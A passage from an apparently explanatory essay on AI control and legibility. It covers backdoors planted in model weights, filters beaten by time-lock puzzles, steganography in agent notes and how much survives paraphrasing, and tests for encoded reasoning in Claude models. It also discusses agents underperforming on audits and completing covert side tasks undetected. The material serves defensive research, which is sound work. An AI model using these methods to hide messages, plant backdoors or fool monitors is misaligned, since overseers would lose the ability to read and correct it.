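A file that the monitor can read may still mean something different to its recipient. A British reader takes 03/04/2026 as 3 April and an American reader takes it as 4 March, and neither has any reason to suspect a problem. Two programs can also read the same file differently, because the written standard for the format may leave some cases open or their programmers may have understood it differently. Many programs also repair faulty files, but they don't all make the same repairs. If a settings file gives the currency twice, one program may use the first value and another the last. A monitor could then read the currency as pounds and approve the file, while the next program reads it as euros.

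This undermines the basic idea of legibility, because the monitor's interpretation differs from the one the recipient will act on. A more intelligent monitor helps little unless it also has exact information about how the recipient's software behaves.

Around 2011, Len Sassaman, Meredith Patterson and Sergey Bratus developed an approach to this problem called language-theoretic security. They proposed treating every input format as a formal language, with an exact grammar that defines which files are valid. A program should check the whole file against the grammar before acting on any of it, and should reject invalid files instead of repairing them. The grammar should also be simple. For the simplest classes of grammar, an algorithm can determine whether two grammars accept the same files. No algorithm can do this in general for many richer formats, so comparing their grammars may not show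 whether two independently written programs accept the same files.

The monitor can go further by parsing the settings, keeping one value for the currency, and passing on a new file that contains only the settings it parsed. The recipient could still misread this short, strict file, but that is much less likely than the monitor and recipient interpreting a messy one differently. However, some legitimate files fail because they rely on lenient parsing, and the new file loses useful features along with ambiguous ones.

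### A backdoor in the weights

Neither a strict grammar nor unpacking makes the retailer's forecasting model readable, and tests on past sales do not show what it does on rare inputs that someone has prepared.

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) ask whether a bank can detect a backdoor in a model that approves or rejects loans. The bank has paid an outside company to train the model, and the company has planted a backdoor that lets anyone with a secret key get the decision they want by slightly changing an application.

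Their first result applies to any such model, if secure digital signatures exist. The company can alter the model so that a bank that can only submit applications and see the decisions will not find, with any feasible amount of computing, any application on which the altered model and the original differ. The altered model is just as accurate, so accuracy tests won't detect the change.

In the second result, the bank can see everything, including the weights and the training data. The company follows the agreed training procedure and tampers only with the random numbers that start it off. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can then distinguish the backdoored model from one trained honestly. They prove this only for one method based on random features and for a simple network with a single hidden layer, and they assume that certain mathematical problems are hard to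 solve. They leave open whether other popular training methods allow such backdoors. They also do not show that any AI agent has planted, or could plant, such a backdoor.

A bank that cannot detect a backdoor may still be able to remove or prevent it. Goldwasser and colleagues found that a little further training may not help, because their signature-based backdoor can survive it. Adding random noise to each application can help if the bank knows roughly how large the secret changes are, but a company that knows what noise to expect can prepare for it, and enough noise will also ruin honest decisions. The more promising approach is for the bank to supply the random numbers itself and require proof that the company followed the procedure. This was considerably more work than training alone, and it does not protect against a company that also designs the procedure. Because the retailer's model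 is small, the retailer has the easier option of rebuilding it with its own random numbers.

Whether a defender can find a backdoor depends heavily on how the attacker installed it. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker who influences the model only through the labels on some training examples. The model has to learn the secret trigger from those examples, so a defender with full access to the model and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can repeat the attacker's training and recover the rule behind the trigger. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker cannot install it this way either. Experiments on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters fitted this prediction.

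Kaneko's defender needs examples of the trigger, which may be hard to get before something goes wrong. The result also concerns working out what the trigger is, rather than detecting that a model has one. Still, the two papers together suggest that a retailer is better off controlling the training program and the random numbers itself, with its agents contributing labels, than accepting finished weights from them.

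### Monitors with less computing power than the agent

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) studies filters that see a language model's inputs and outputs but not its internals. Both matter for agents, because the note one agent writes is also the next agent's prompt.

Ball and colleagues' main theorem relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but take a set amount of computation to solve, with no known shortcut. If such puzzles exist, so do language models for which a harmful prompt can look exactly like an innocent one to any filter that runs significantly faster than the model. Only the model has time to solve the puzzle and find the instruction inside. This is a realistic worry for a deployer who saves money by using a small monitor. It does not apply to a monitor that can do as much computation as the agent, although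 Ball and colleagues ask who would then check the monitor, and why the deployer would not give it the agent's job.

A second theorem concerns outputs and holds even for filters with more computing power than the model. For any language model, there is another, about equally fast, whose outputs are harmful by some measure. No efficient filter can distinguish these outputs from the first model's. Ball and colleagues choose both the second model and the measure of harm in their proof, so the theorem shows that judging harm from an output can be infeasible, but not that this is true for the kinds of harm a retailer worries about. They add that in some situations the only way to judge an action may be to carry it out.

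Ball and colleagues admit that the models in their proofs may behave in contrived ways. They reply that theoretical weaknesses tend to become real ones, as in 2016, when someone used a seemingly far-fetched flaw in Ethereum contracts to steal more than 60 million dollars. This is a fair reason to take the theorems seriously, but the paper's conclusion that external filters cannot achieve safety is too broad. A proof that some models defeat every filter does not establish that a given model does. The main theorem also assumes that innocent prompts are highly varied, so it does not cover a form with a few boxes and a short list of permitted answers, which has no room for a puzzle.

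Rewriting also fails in the worst case. Ball and colleagues show that if a hidden mark can survive every edit in some class, then harmful prompts can survive a filter limited to those edits. As in the earlier work on wardens, the result depends on how much the filter is allowed to edit. Access to the weights would not solve everything either, since Goldwasser and colleagues' second result holds even against a reader who has all of them.

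### Checking a proof instead of reading the code

A monitor may not need to understand an artifact if the agent can prove that it meets the monitor's requirements. George Necula proposed this for programs in 1997 and called it proof-carrying code. The recipient publishes a safety policy, such as a rule that a program may use only certain parts of the computer's memory. The program's author attaches a formal proof that the program obeys the policy, and a small checker on the recipient's machine checks each step of the proof. Finding the proof may be hard, but checking it is mechanical, and the recipient doesn't have to trust the author. If someone alters the program on the way, the checker rejects it unless the proof still shows that the altered program obeys the policy.

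Proof-carrying code is still subject to Rice's theorem. As Pérez-Acle points out, it accepts programs that arrive with proofs and excludes infinitely many safe ones that don't. It shifts the hard work from the monitor to the agent, which has to find the proof. If the agent fails, the monitor refuses the program without having to investigate it.

For a long time this was too laborious for most software. *Provably safe systems* (2023) proposed that AI should write the proofs, and also suggested replacing neural networks with ordinary, verified programs that do the same job. If that worked, the retailer could replace its unreadable forecasting model with readable code with no loss of performance. But someone, probably another AI, would first have to work out from the weights what the network does.

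Writing verified code from scratch has proved easier. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) gave language models formal specifications and asked for programs that provably meet them. The models succeeded on 82.2 percent of tasks in Dafny, a language designed for verification, 44.2 percent in Verus, which verifies Rust programs, and 26.8 percent in Lean, used mainly for mathematics. On a harder set of Lean tasks based on numerical software, all the models together solved 7.6 percent. These figures are from September 2025, when the strongest models tested were Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5, and current models can probably do much better. Success in Dafny verification had already risen from 68 percent in June 2024 to 89 percent for the best single model.

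A much larger example came from mathematics on November 20, 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge had found it with Claude, the company's AI. Maier (2026) writes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that there was no paper, only a four-page note and source code in Lean. The code ran to 17 million lines. Reading it at ten lines a minute, forty hours a week, would take more than thirteen years. Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one independently written checker accepted the full proof in under 28 minutes.

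The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the result the next day, after volunteers had confirmed four things.

| What had to hold | How the volunteers established it |
|---|---|
| The formal statement really expresses the Riemann hypothesis | Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it |
| The code compiles | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof |
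| The code proves that statement and not another | Two independent tools compared the theorem with a separate copy of the statement |
| The proof is valid | Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted it |

They ran the last of these checks on an inert copy of the proof, in case the source contained malicious code that could interfere with a checker. Two of the checkers came with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, as long as standard set theory is sound.

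Mathematicians could be certain that the result was true well before they could follow why. Two days after the release, Rubinstein (2026) posted *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, a 265-page draft intended to explain the proof in ordinary mathematical language. The draft reduced the central inequality to thirteen statements and proved none of them outright.

A valid proof can contain a lot of material that nobody has accounted for. A shortened version released on November 25 had about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original, so almost all of the original was unnecessary to prove the theorem. The checkers accepted the surplus, and they would also have accepted a message hidden in it. A mathematician who only wants to use the theorem can keep the statement and discard the proof. The retailer could likewise discard the proof attached to a forecasting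 program, but it would have to keep the program, including any free choices the agent made in writing it.

### Somebody still has to read the specification

A proof checker can confirm that an artifact meets a formal statement, but not that the statement is the right one. People had to judge that for the Riemann hypothesis, but they had very little to read. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, as a treemap* shows that two files contain the whole claim and the other 175,185 prove it. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had published the statement of the original hypothesis more than a year earlier, in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, so it did not come from Alpöge or Claude. The release also proved a more general hypothesis, for which Rubinstein set out the formal statements and explained why they mean what they should.

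Few specifications are this easy to get right. Mathematicians had agreed for more than a century on what the Riemann hypothesis means, but the retailer has no such agreed definition of a good forecasting program. Suppose it asks for a program that lists sales in date order, and specifies only that the dates must never go backwards. A program that outputs an empty list meets this specification, and so does one that leaves out every sale over a thousand pounds. The retailer can add that every sale must appear exactly once, but it must also remember to specify what the program may read, where it may write and how long it may take. If the specification doesn't limit where the program may write, a program proved to meet it could also copy customer records into another file.

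If an agent writes both the program and its specification, the monitor has to read the specification with as much suspicion as it would have read the code. Reading the specification usually takes less time, but this advantage shrinks as the specification grows, and a full description of a complicated program can be nearly as hard to understand as the program itself.

### Guarantees that don't depend on reading

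James Mickens, a computer scientist at Harvard, argues in *The Implications of Linguistic Illegibility for LLM Security* (2026) that security should not rest on what a model writes. Mickens reasons that a language model computes with numbers and uses language only at the beginning and the end, and that translating between the two loses information. The model's words may therefore misrepresent what it is doing, even if nobody intended this, and so may words that researchers extract from inside it. Mickens concludes that if this is always possible, no security mechanism that relies on such words, including chain-of-thought monitoring, can be completely sound.

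Mickens favours taint tracking, in which software marks all data from the model and follows the mark wherever the data goes. The deployer decides in advance which parts of the system such data must never influence. The retailer might let the agent's forecasts affect how many umbrellas it orders, but not which bank account it pays or which tests a new program has to pass. If the tracking works, those limits hold whether or not anyone can read the forecasting model. Mickens would keep language-based monitoring and put taint tracking underneath it. Mickens would also add strong isolation between programs, as well as outside audits of how companies configure the tracking.

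Taint tracking is weaker where the agent is supposed to have influence. The retailer wants the forecasts to affect its orders, and the taint mark does not show whether the agent made them honestly. Strict separation also rules out some useful work. *From Models to Services* (2026) describes CaMeL, a system in which one model writes a program based only on the user's request, and a second model reads untrusted material but cannot choose which tools to use. Instructions hidden in a supplier's email then cannot change which steps the program takes. But the retailer also cannot ask the agent to read the email and do whatever it reasonably requires, because the next step would depend on what the supplier wrote.

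## Experiments on paraphrasing text before it is passed on

The retailer's monitor can have a trusted model reword the agent's note before the second agent reads it, even though the monitor can't rebuild the note from source or check a proof of it. Researchers have measured how much hidden information survives this paraphrasing, as well as its drawbacks.

Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, developed the method that later work builds on. They worked at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and were mainly worried that a model might hide steps of its reasoning in innocent-looking text. To show this was possible, they trained GPT-3.5-Turbo to give political answers that matched the user's views, which it could work out only by doing a small calculation from the user's biography. When the model had to answer at once, it matched the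 user 54 percent of the time. When they trained it to encode the intermediate result in harmless wording, it reached 80 percent on average, although two of the six training runs failed to learn the encoding. Similar wording chosen at random gave no advantage.

### A sender, a paraphraser and a receiver

Models of the time did not seem to do this unprompted, so there was no natural case on which to test a defence. Roger and Greenblatt instead built the strongest hiding schemes they could, as programs that were free to call language models, and ran each one through the same trial:

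1. A sender answers a question and hides a random string of n bits in the answer.
2. A trusted model rewords the answer.
3. A receiver who knows the scheme tries to recover the string from the new wording.
4. A judge scores the quality of the answer before and after.

In most trials, the sender was GPT-4 and the paraphraser was GPT-3.5-Turbo. The paraphraser had to be the weaker model because one that could read the hidden string might also preserve it. Roger and Greenblatt tried two sets of instructions. In one, they told the paraphraser to change the phrasing and keep all the information. In the other, which they called context-aware, they also showed it the question and told it to keep only what was relevant to the answer.

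The experiments used 256 instructions from AlpacaEval, a varied dataset with many open-ended requests, such as describing the benefits of exercise. They also used 254 maths questions from AQUA-RAT, which call for step-by-step reasoning. GPT-4 compared each answer with one from a weaker model, and the quality score was the percentage of answers that GPT-4 preferred to the weaker model's. On the maths questions, the score reflected only how good the reasoning looked, not whether the final answer was right.

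To measure capacity, they counted the fraction f of trials in which the receiver recovered the whole string, and treated every other trial as a total loss:

C = n − f log₂(1/f) − (1 − f) log₂[(2ⁿ − 1)/(1 − f)]

For long strings, this is roughly f × n. It understates the true capacity because it treats a receiver who gets most of a string right as having learned nothing. Roger and Greenblatt tried two other estimates and found that the choice of estimate made little difference to their results.

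Some schemes could hide several bits in each answer without noticeably lowering its quality. Paraphrasing almost always reduced the hidden information to less than 2 bits per answer, or about 3 bits per kilobyte of text. Only the schemes that damaged the answers most got more than one bit past the paraphrasing.

The figure also relies on a second defence, a filter that penalises answers that look suspicious. Roger and Greenblatt explain why paraphrasing alone may fail against a crude scheme. Suppose that the paraphraser and the receiver each notice the hidden string with probability q, independently of each other, and that the paraphraser removes it whenever it notices. The string then gets through only if the paraphraser misses it and the receiver doesn't, so the average capacity is about

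n × q × (1 − q)

For a 30-bit string and q = 0.5, that is 7.5 bits. Even if each notices it nine times in ten, 2.7 bits remain. A filter helps because strings that are easy to notice also tend to look odd, but one scheme adapted to avoid the filter still averaged 2 bits per answer after paraphrasing.

### An average, not a guarantee

That average of 2 bits came from a scheme that sent 30-bit strings. Under Roger and Greenblatt's formula, it corresponds to a receiver who recovers the entire string from about 8 percent of answers, or one in every twelve or thirteen, and nothing from the rest. A deployer who hears only "2 bits per answer" may mistake this for a small, steady leak.

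The total also grows with the amount of text. The retailer's fifty agents make 500 deliveries a day, which comes to 10 megabytes if each contains 20 kilobytes of prose. At 3 bits per kilobyte, those deliveries could still carry about 30,000 bits a day, or just under 4 kilobytes. That is about 0.35 bits per second, a rate that would have been acceptable in most settings under the Orange Book, but it would leak a 128-bit encryption key in about six minutes.

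The true figure for a real agent could be lower or higher. Roger and Greenblatt gave their schemes advantages that a language model may lack. Their programs could carry out long calculations, sender and receiver could agree on a secret beforehand, and people could spend hundreds of hours improving a scheme. But a more advanced model might discover irregularities in language that no human designer would think to use. The answers also had room for more hidden information. The two schemes that survived paraphrasing best tried to send 30 bits per answer, while open-ended answers from Llama 2, a small model whose word probabilities the researchers could read, contained about 783 bits of entropy.

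They also left out schemes that exploit a particular paraphraser's weaknesses, reasoning that a deployer could move last by training the paraphraser after fixing the agent's weights. This is sensible, but they did not train such a paraphraser, and a retailer that buys one off the shelf and leaves it unchanged for a year lets the agent's developer move last. The figure of 3 bits per kilobyte therefore describes the schemes that two researchers tested on two datasets in 2023. It is useful for estimating the scale of the problem, but a deployer cannot rely on it as an upper limit.

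### What rewording costs

On the maths questions, paraphrasing reduced quality very little compared with the difference in quality between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo. On the open-ended instructions, it lowered the scores of both models' answers by 8 percent.

Roger and Greenblatt tested whether the weaker model was simply answering the maths questions itself by comparing the paraphrases with simpler ways to remove hidden information. For example, they kept GPT-4's final answer but deleted its reasoning, or gave GPT-3.5-Turbo the final answer as a hint and asked it to write new reasoning. The context-aware paraphrases scored better than any of these and kept almost all of GPT-4's advantage. A weaker model can apparently pass on a stronger model's ideas even if it could not have produced them.

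However, these scores don't measure whether the paraphrase preserved the numbers. In one example from Roger and Greenblatt, the original answer gives the probability of drawing a king and then a heart as 1/20, and the paraphrase gives 1/208. The paraphraser corrected a multiplication but kept the faulty argument, so both answers are wrong. The correct answer is 1/52. A judge of style might not object to a changed figure, but it would be a problem in a retailer's note about prices.

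Anwar and colleagues measured this kind of damage. They had a model reword summaries of loan applications, telling it either to keep all details (gentle paraphrasing) or to disrupt anything that might carry a hidden signal (aggressive paraphrasing). In a second check, a model found that the gentle paraphrases preserved the content in 97 percent of cases and the aggressive ones in 84 percent. They then took 2,000 summaries with nothing hidden in them and asked another model to decide each loan. The finances alone predicted the correct decision only about 70 percent of the time, so even with the original summaries, the model could not score much higher.

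| Summaries given to the model | All loans decided correctly | Loans it should accept | Loans it should reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69% | 71% | 67% |
| Gently reworded | 67% | 69% | 66% |
| Aggressively reworded | 66% | 74% | 59% |

Overall accuracy fell by only three points, but the model became noticeably worse at rejecting bad loans. The aggressive paraphraser tended to leave out the precise figures that counted against an applicant, or make them vague. In one case it changed annual expenses of $18,742 to monthly expenses of $18,742, overstating them twelvefold. A retailer that monitored only average accuracy could miss a bias like this, so it should prevent the paraphraser from changing figures, dates and names, for example by copying them separately and checking that they match.

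Paraphrasing was cheap in 2023. Roger and Greenblatt calculated that using GPT-3.5-Turbo to reword GPT-4's output would add about 5 percent to the price of producing it. The delay was a bigger problem. GPT-3.5-Turbo was only about twice as fast as GPT-4, so rewording an answer took half as long as writing it, and the total wait grew by 50 percent. Both figures reflect prices and speeds in October 2023. For texts of similar length, a deployer can update them with two ratios:

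extra cost ≈ paraphraser's price per word ÷ agent's price per word

extra delay ≈ agent's speed ÷ paraphraser's speed

The delay matters little for a report someone will read tomorrow, but it adds up in a long exchange between agents, where each has to wait for the paraphrased reply before continuing.

Roger and Greenblatt expected paraphrasing to cause a negligible loss of quality in many tasks where a model's value lies in clear ideas, such as planning, mathematics or law, and a larger loss where exact wording matters, as in poetry or editing. The loan experiment suggests that a planning memo can remain useful after a loose paraphrase if its argument is still clear, but that a memo full of figures may not.

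### What a paraphraser must leave alone

A paraphraser can change only what the recipient doesn't need, so it can remove less when the text must stay close to the original. Roger and Greenblatt describe two situations in which a weaker model used as the paraphraser will leave too much unchanged.

Sometimes the paraphraser understands the text but can't produce a good alternative. If an agent illustrates an abstract idea with an example, the choice of example could carry information, and the paraphraser may be unable to think of another that works as well. A large prime number for use in cryptography is a more extreme case. The paraphraser may recognise that the agent could have chosen the number for a hidden reason, yet be unable to generate a replacement. Later experiments confirm that information carried by a text's content, rather than its wording, largely survives paraphrasing.

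An ordinary business note contains many choices of this kind. Suppose the agent recommends testing the new forecasts in a particular one of the retailer's 400 shops. The paraphraser can change every other word in the sentence, but it has to keep the shop. If all the shops would serve equally well, this single choice could carry log₂400 ≈ 8.6 bits. To remove those bits, the monitor would have to take over part of the agent's job and choose the shop independently, perhaps at random from a list of suitable ones.

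Code poses a different problem because the paraphraser may be unable to identify which changes are safe. Two successive function calls may be interchangeable, or the second may depend on something the first does elsewhere in a large program. A weak model may flag their order as a possible hidden message without being able to tell which case applies. Swapping dependent calls would break the program, while keeping the original order would preserve any information hidden in it.

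Roger and Greenblatt suggest making the agent write text that is easier to paraphrase. An evaluator could penalise an obscure example where a standard one exists, or a prime number that does not come from a common cryptographic library. Coding standards could reduce the number of optional choices. These measures would apply the canonical form while the agent writes instead of afterwards. Roger and Greenblatt did not test them on code, and said it was unclear how well standardisation would work there.

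Paraphrasing may become harder to do well as agents improve. The paraphraser has to be too weak to preserve a hidden message but strong enough to preserve everything else. Such a paraphraser may exist if the best agent is only slightly ahead of the best trusted model. Roger and Greenblatt warn that if the gap becomes large, paraphrasing might damage performance too much to be worthwhile.

### Counting usefulness instead of bits

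Roger and Greenblatt could count the surviving bits because they knew what the sender had hidden, but a retailer doesn't know whether its agent has hidden anything. For this situation, Anwar and colleagues designed the steganographic gap, which uses a trusted reader with abilities similar to the intended reader's.

They begin by defining how much use a reader can make of a text. Let X be what the reader already has, Z the text, and Y the correct answer to a test question. A function u scores the reader's answer, for example with 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. V is the set of methods d that this kind of reader could use to turn what it sees into an answer. The best average score without the text is

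U(Y | X) = max over d in V of E[u(Y, d(X))]

and the best average score with it is

U(Y | X, Z) = max over d in V of E[u(Y, d(X, Z))]

The usable information in the text is the improvement:

I(Z → Y) = U(Y | X, Z) − U(Y | X)

This depends on the reader as well as the text. A detailed report in French contains no usable information for a reader who knows only English. The steganographic gap is the difference between the two readers:

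Δ = I(intended reader) − I(trusted reader)

Dividing it by the intended reader's usable information gives a normalised gap, which is easier to compare across tasks:

Δ / I(intended reader) = 1 − I(trusted reader) / I(intended reader)

Suppose the retailer asks which of two versions of a program the second agent should install. Without the first agent's note, the second agent and the trusted reader each choose correctly half the time. With it, the second agent is right 90 percent of the time and the trusted reader 60 percent. The note improves their scores by 40 and 10 percentage points, so the gap is 30 points. The normalised gap is 30/40, or 0.75, which means that three quarters of the note's benefit is available only to the second agent.

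Anwar and colleagues tested the measure on models that had to track a coin through a series of flips. They trained one model to reason without codewords and others to reason with them. A model with four codewords improved its accuracy by 52 percentage points when it could read its own reasoning. With a trusted reader that knew none of the codewords, the normalised gap was 0.92, so that reader got only 8 percent of the benefit. The gap was 0.29 with a reader that knew two of the four, and close to 0 when both readers were the same model. In a different pairing, the trusted reader also lacked two codewords but the gap was 0.70, so the number of codewords a reader lacks is not enough to tell how much of the benefit it misses.

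The trusted reader did better with more time to think, because it began to work out the codewords. Its model family also seemed to matter. In another experiment, Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to reason in a cipher and found smaller gaps for trusted readers based on GPT-4.1 than for those based on GPT-5. They suggest that models from the same family may share habits that help them read each other's codes, although stricter safeguards in GPT-5 might also explain the difference. A monitor from the same family as the agent could therefore be the better choice for this job, even though it may share the agent's blind spots.

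This measure handles very short messages better than an average of bits per kilobyte does. A single hidden bit that signals the second agent to approve a flawed change would barely affect the average, but it could produce a large steganographic gap because it would strongly affect what the second agent does. A long hidden message that affects nothing in the test would produce no gap.

The auditor therefore has to ask the right question. Anwar and colleagues disguised the words but not the numbers in some solutions to maths problems. The gap was near zero when they asked readers to find the answer, since the numbers were enough, but it rose sharply when they asked whether the writer had remarked on being tested. A retailer would need questions about the things it fears most, such as leaked customer data or a request to skip a test.

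A text with a zero gap can also contain information it shouldn't. Anwar and colleagues trained a model to write loan summaries that hinted at the right decision without mentioning the applicant's nationality, on which the decision depended. A trusted reader could use the hints at least as well as the model could, so they measured no positive gap. By their definition the summaries hid nothing, but a bank forbidden to consider nationality might still object to them.

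### When the measure works

Anwar and colleagues state three conditions for the test. The auditor must be able to intercept the text and show it to each reader separately. It must also be able to observe their responses in a controlled setting, without irreversible consequences. Finally, any hidden content must affect the intended reader's behaviour soon enough for the test to catch it.

The retailer can meet the first two conditions for a note between agents by replaying the note to copies of the second agent in a sandbox. The last condition is harder to meet. If a note leads the second agent to act differently only during the Christmas sales, a test in July will probably not detect the change.

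Even when all three hold, the result depends on getting the best performance from both readers. If the trusted reader does worse than it could, the gap will be too large and the auditor may accuse an innocent agent. This happened in one experiment, where the trusted reader decided only 48 percent of loans correctly because the summaries were in an unfamiliar style. It reached 65 percent when the researchers had it rewrite each summary in its own style first. A gap can also appear because the trusted reader is less capable. Anwar and colleagues recommend comparing several trusted readers, since a gap that persists with strong ones is better evidence of a code.

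The opposite error occurs if the intended reader does worse than it could, perhaps deliberately. Anwar and colleagues argue that an agent would find it hard to underperform convincingly. Ignoring the note would look odd, so the agent would have to match the trusted reader's performance, and the auditor can keep that reader's identity secret. They have not shown that a capable agent would fail to do this.

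Testing this way takes much more computation than rewording a note once. Each test needs questions with known answers and several runs of two readers, with and without the text. A deployer is more likely to test a sample of messages, or to use the test to choose between paraphrasers, than to test everything its agents write.

### Training a paraphraser to reveal the code

A paraphraser can close the steganographic gap by making the text less useful to the intended reader, as Roger and Greenblatt's defence does when it scrambles a hidden string. It can also close the gap by putting the hidden content into plain words, which makes the text more useful to the trusted reader.

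Anwar and colleagues trained a small model, with 3 billion parameters, to reword the coin-flip reasoning of the model that used four codewords. The training rewarded it for a small gap and penalised it whenever the new wording changed the intended reader's answer. Destroying the information would have changed many answers, so the paraphraser could succeed only by making the information accessible to the other reader. It nearly eliminated the gap while keeping the text useful to the intended reader. A paraphraser trained the same way but without the reward for a small gap did not achieve this.

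This result is attractive for someone who wants legible output, because the monitor gets text it can understand and the agent's work survives. It resembles attempts to translate a model's solutions into a form that a weaker checker can verify. But Roger and Greenblatt wanted a paraphraser that was too weak to read hidden messages, whereas Anwar and colleagues trained one that learned to reveal them. A paraphraser that can reveal a hidden message could presumably also pass it on still hidden, so the deployer needs some other reason to trust the paraphraser.

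The training also requires a code to practise on, an intended reader whose answers the trainer can observe, and a task with known answers. The coin-flip experiment had all three, and its vocabulary was tiny. It is still unknown whether the same training would work on business notes or on a code the paraphraser had never seen.

### Testing for hidden reasoning by retraining

Anthropic uses paraphrasing for a different purpose, to test whether its models rely on hidden information in their reasoning. Anwar and colleagues (2026) described Anthropic as the only leading developer to have publicly reported such tests. The method comes from *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?* (Roger, 2025), where "scratchpad" means the model's chain of thought.

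Roger took 10,000 scratchpads in which an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet had solved maths problems correctly, and had another Claude model paraphrase them. Roger then trained two copies of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's base model, which had not yet learned to reason this way, one on the original scratchpads and the other on the paraphrases. The two scored almost the same on a standard set of maths problems, which suggests that the exact wording did not carry important reasoning. Models trained with empty scratchpads, or to count to 3,000 before answering, did poorly, so the content of the reasoning did matter.

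In an exploratory experiment, Roger paraphrased a model's reasoning while the model was still working, and the interruptions themselves seemed to distract it. Asking the model to divide its thoughts into labelled blocks reduced its accuracy by 7 percent, even with no paraphrasing. A deployer who rewords text only when it passes from one agent to another avoids this particular problem.

Anthropic repeated the retraining test with 11,000 maths transcripts for the Claude Opus 4.6 system card, a report on the model's testing published in February 2026. The two retrained models again performed very similarly, and Anthropic concluded that most of the information the model used from its scratchpads on maths tasks was probably understandable to humans. In April, Anthropic reported a similar result for Claude Mythos Preview, with 9,000 transcripts. The test takes a lot of computing, so both times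 Anthropic used scratchpads from a partly trained version of the model. It expected any hidden reasoning to develop gradually and therefore to be present by then.

Anwar and colleagues argue that both outcomes of this test are hard to interpret. If the two copies perform equally well, the model may have hidden nothing, or the paraphraser may have left the hidden information in place. If the copy trained on paraphrases does worse, it may have lost a hidden code or only ordinary content that the paraphraser damaged. In their loan experiments, the gentle paraphraser, whose instructions they had adapted from Roger's, left at least some of the hidden information usable in most cases. The aggressive paraphraser removed more of it but also did the damage described above. Roger had already acknowledged both difficulties and tried to limit them by asking for standardised wording in a common format.

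The objection weakens Anthropic's conclusion but does not overturn it. As Anwar and colleagues concede, they planted their codes deliberately, and codes that arise during ordinary training might be messier and easier to disrupt. Loan summaries also leave more room to hide information in their content than maths solutions do. Their results show that the test can fail, but not that it failed for any of these Claude models.

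The test has a more basic limitation for a deployer who wants every output to be legible, because it detects only hidden information that helps a model solve maths problems. Removing a message meant for another agent would not change the maths score, so the test would miss it. Anthropic cautions that even if Mythos Preview's scratchpads contain nothing in code, the model may not write down everything a monitor would want to know.

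The contents page of Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) lists no test for encoded reasoning, though Anthropic may have run one without giving it a heading. Anthropic found that the model was among the best it had tested at controlling what appears in its reasoning and at completing covert side tasks undetected. It took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

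## Experiments on accuracy lost when answers must be checkable

A paraphraser changes the text after the agent has finished. A developer can also train or instruct the agent to write answers that a monitor can check, but the agent may then give worse answers, a loss called the legibility tax.

The idea of a performance tax comes from a blog post, *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (Leike, 2022). It refers to the ability an AI system loses when it is made to behave as people intend, as distinct from the effort spent on development and the delays before release. The post does not mention legibility, but OpenAI researchers, including Leike, applied the idea to it two years later.

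Leike preferred to measure the tax in extra computing. If a safer model has to write two answers and keep the better one to match its rival, it needs twice the computing, a tax of 100 percent. Leike thought even a 10 percent tax might be too high where customers can easily switch to a competitor, but that a tenfold or even hundredfold tax might be tolerable for AI systems doing safety research. Most experiments report only accuracy, so a method can show no loss and still need twice the computing.

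### A small verifier and a sneaky prover

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school maths problems, rewarding it only for correct final answers. Its accuracy rose, but it began to solve each problem in several ways, and its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible. Human contractors then had 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was correct. They made nearly twice as many errors as they did with solutions from a less heavily trained model, according to OpenAI's summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024). The contractors' accuracy fell most on problems that the model could not reliably solve, where checking is most useful.

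Kirchner and colleagues wanted a large model, the prover, to write solutions that a much smaller model, the verifier, could check. They defined checkability by two conditions:

- *Completeness*: for every problem, the helpful prover gives a correct solution and the verifier accepts it.
- *Soundness*: the verifier rejects every incorrect solution, even from a prover of the same kind that is trying to fool it.

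Real models can meet these conditions only approximately. To get closer, the researchers repeated three steps:

1. They trained the verifier to score solutions to problems with known answers, using a mixture of correct and incorrect solutions.
2. They trained the prover in two roles. The helpful prover earned its reward for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and the sneaky prover for incorrect ones that did.
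3. They added the new solutions to the verifier's training data and began the next round with fresh copies of both models.

In the version that worked best, the prover wrote a batch of solutions to each problem. If V′ is the amount by which a solution's score exceeded the batch average, its reward was

- V′ if V′ > 0 and the solution suited the role
- −V′ if V′ > 0 and it did not
- −1 if V′ ≤ 0

The helpful prover lost reward when the verifier found a correct solution unconvincing, which is one way a legibility tax can arise. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put correctness first, but training went worse. They suspected the two prover roles had drifted into different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without following the mathematics.

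The sneaky prover's mistakes became subtler over the rounds. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45. An early sneaky solution multiplied 5 by 9 and got 36. A later one stated that Shawna was five times as old as Aliya, then reached 75 with no arithmetic errors.

In the main human test, 75 contractors made nearly 16,000 judgements. They judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately when the solutions came from later rounds, and by the end these were as easy to judge as the model's solutions before training. This is encouraging because the training used only a small model's judgements. The evidence that later sneaky solutions fooled more people is weaker, because it came from a pilot in which ten people saw the rounds in order over a month and may have learned or grown tired.

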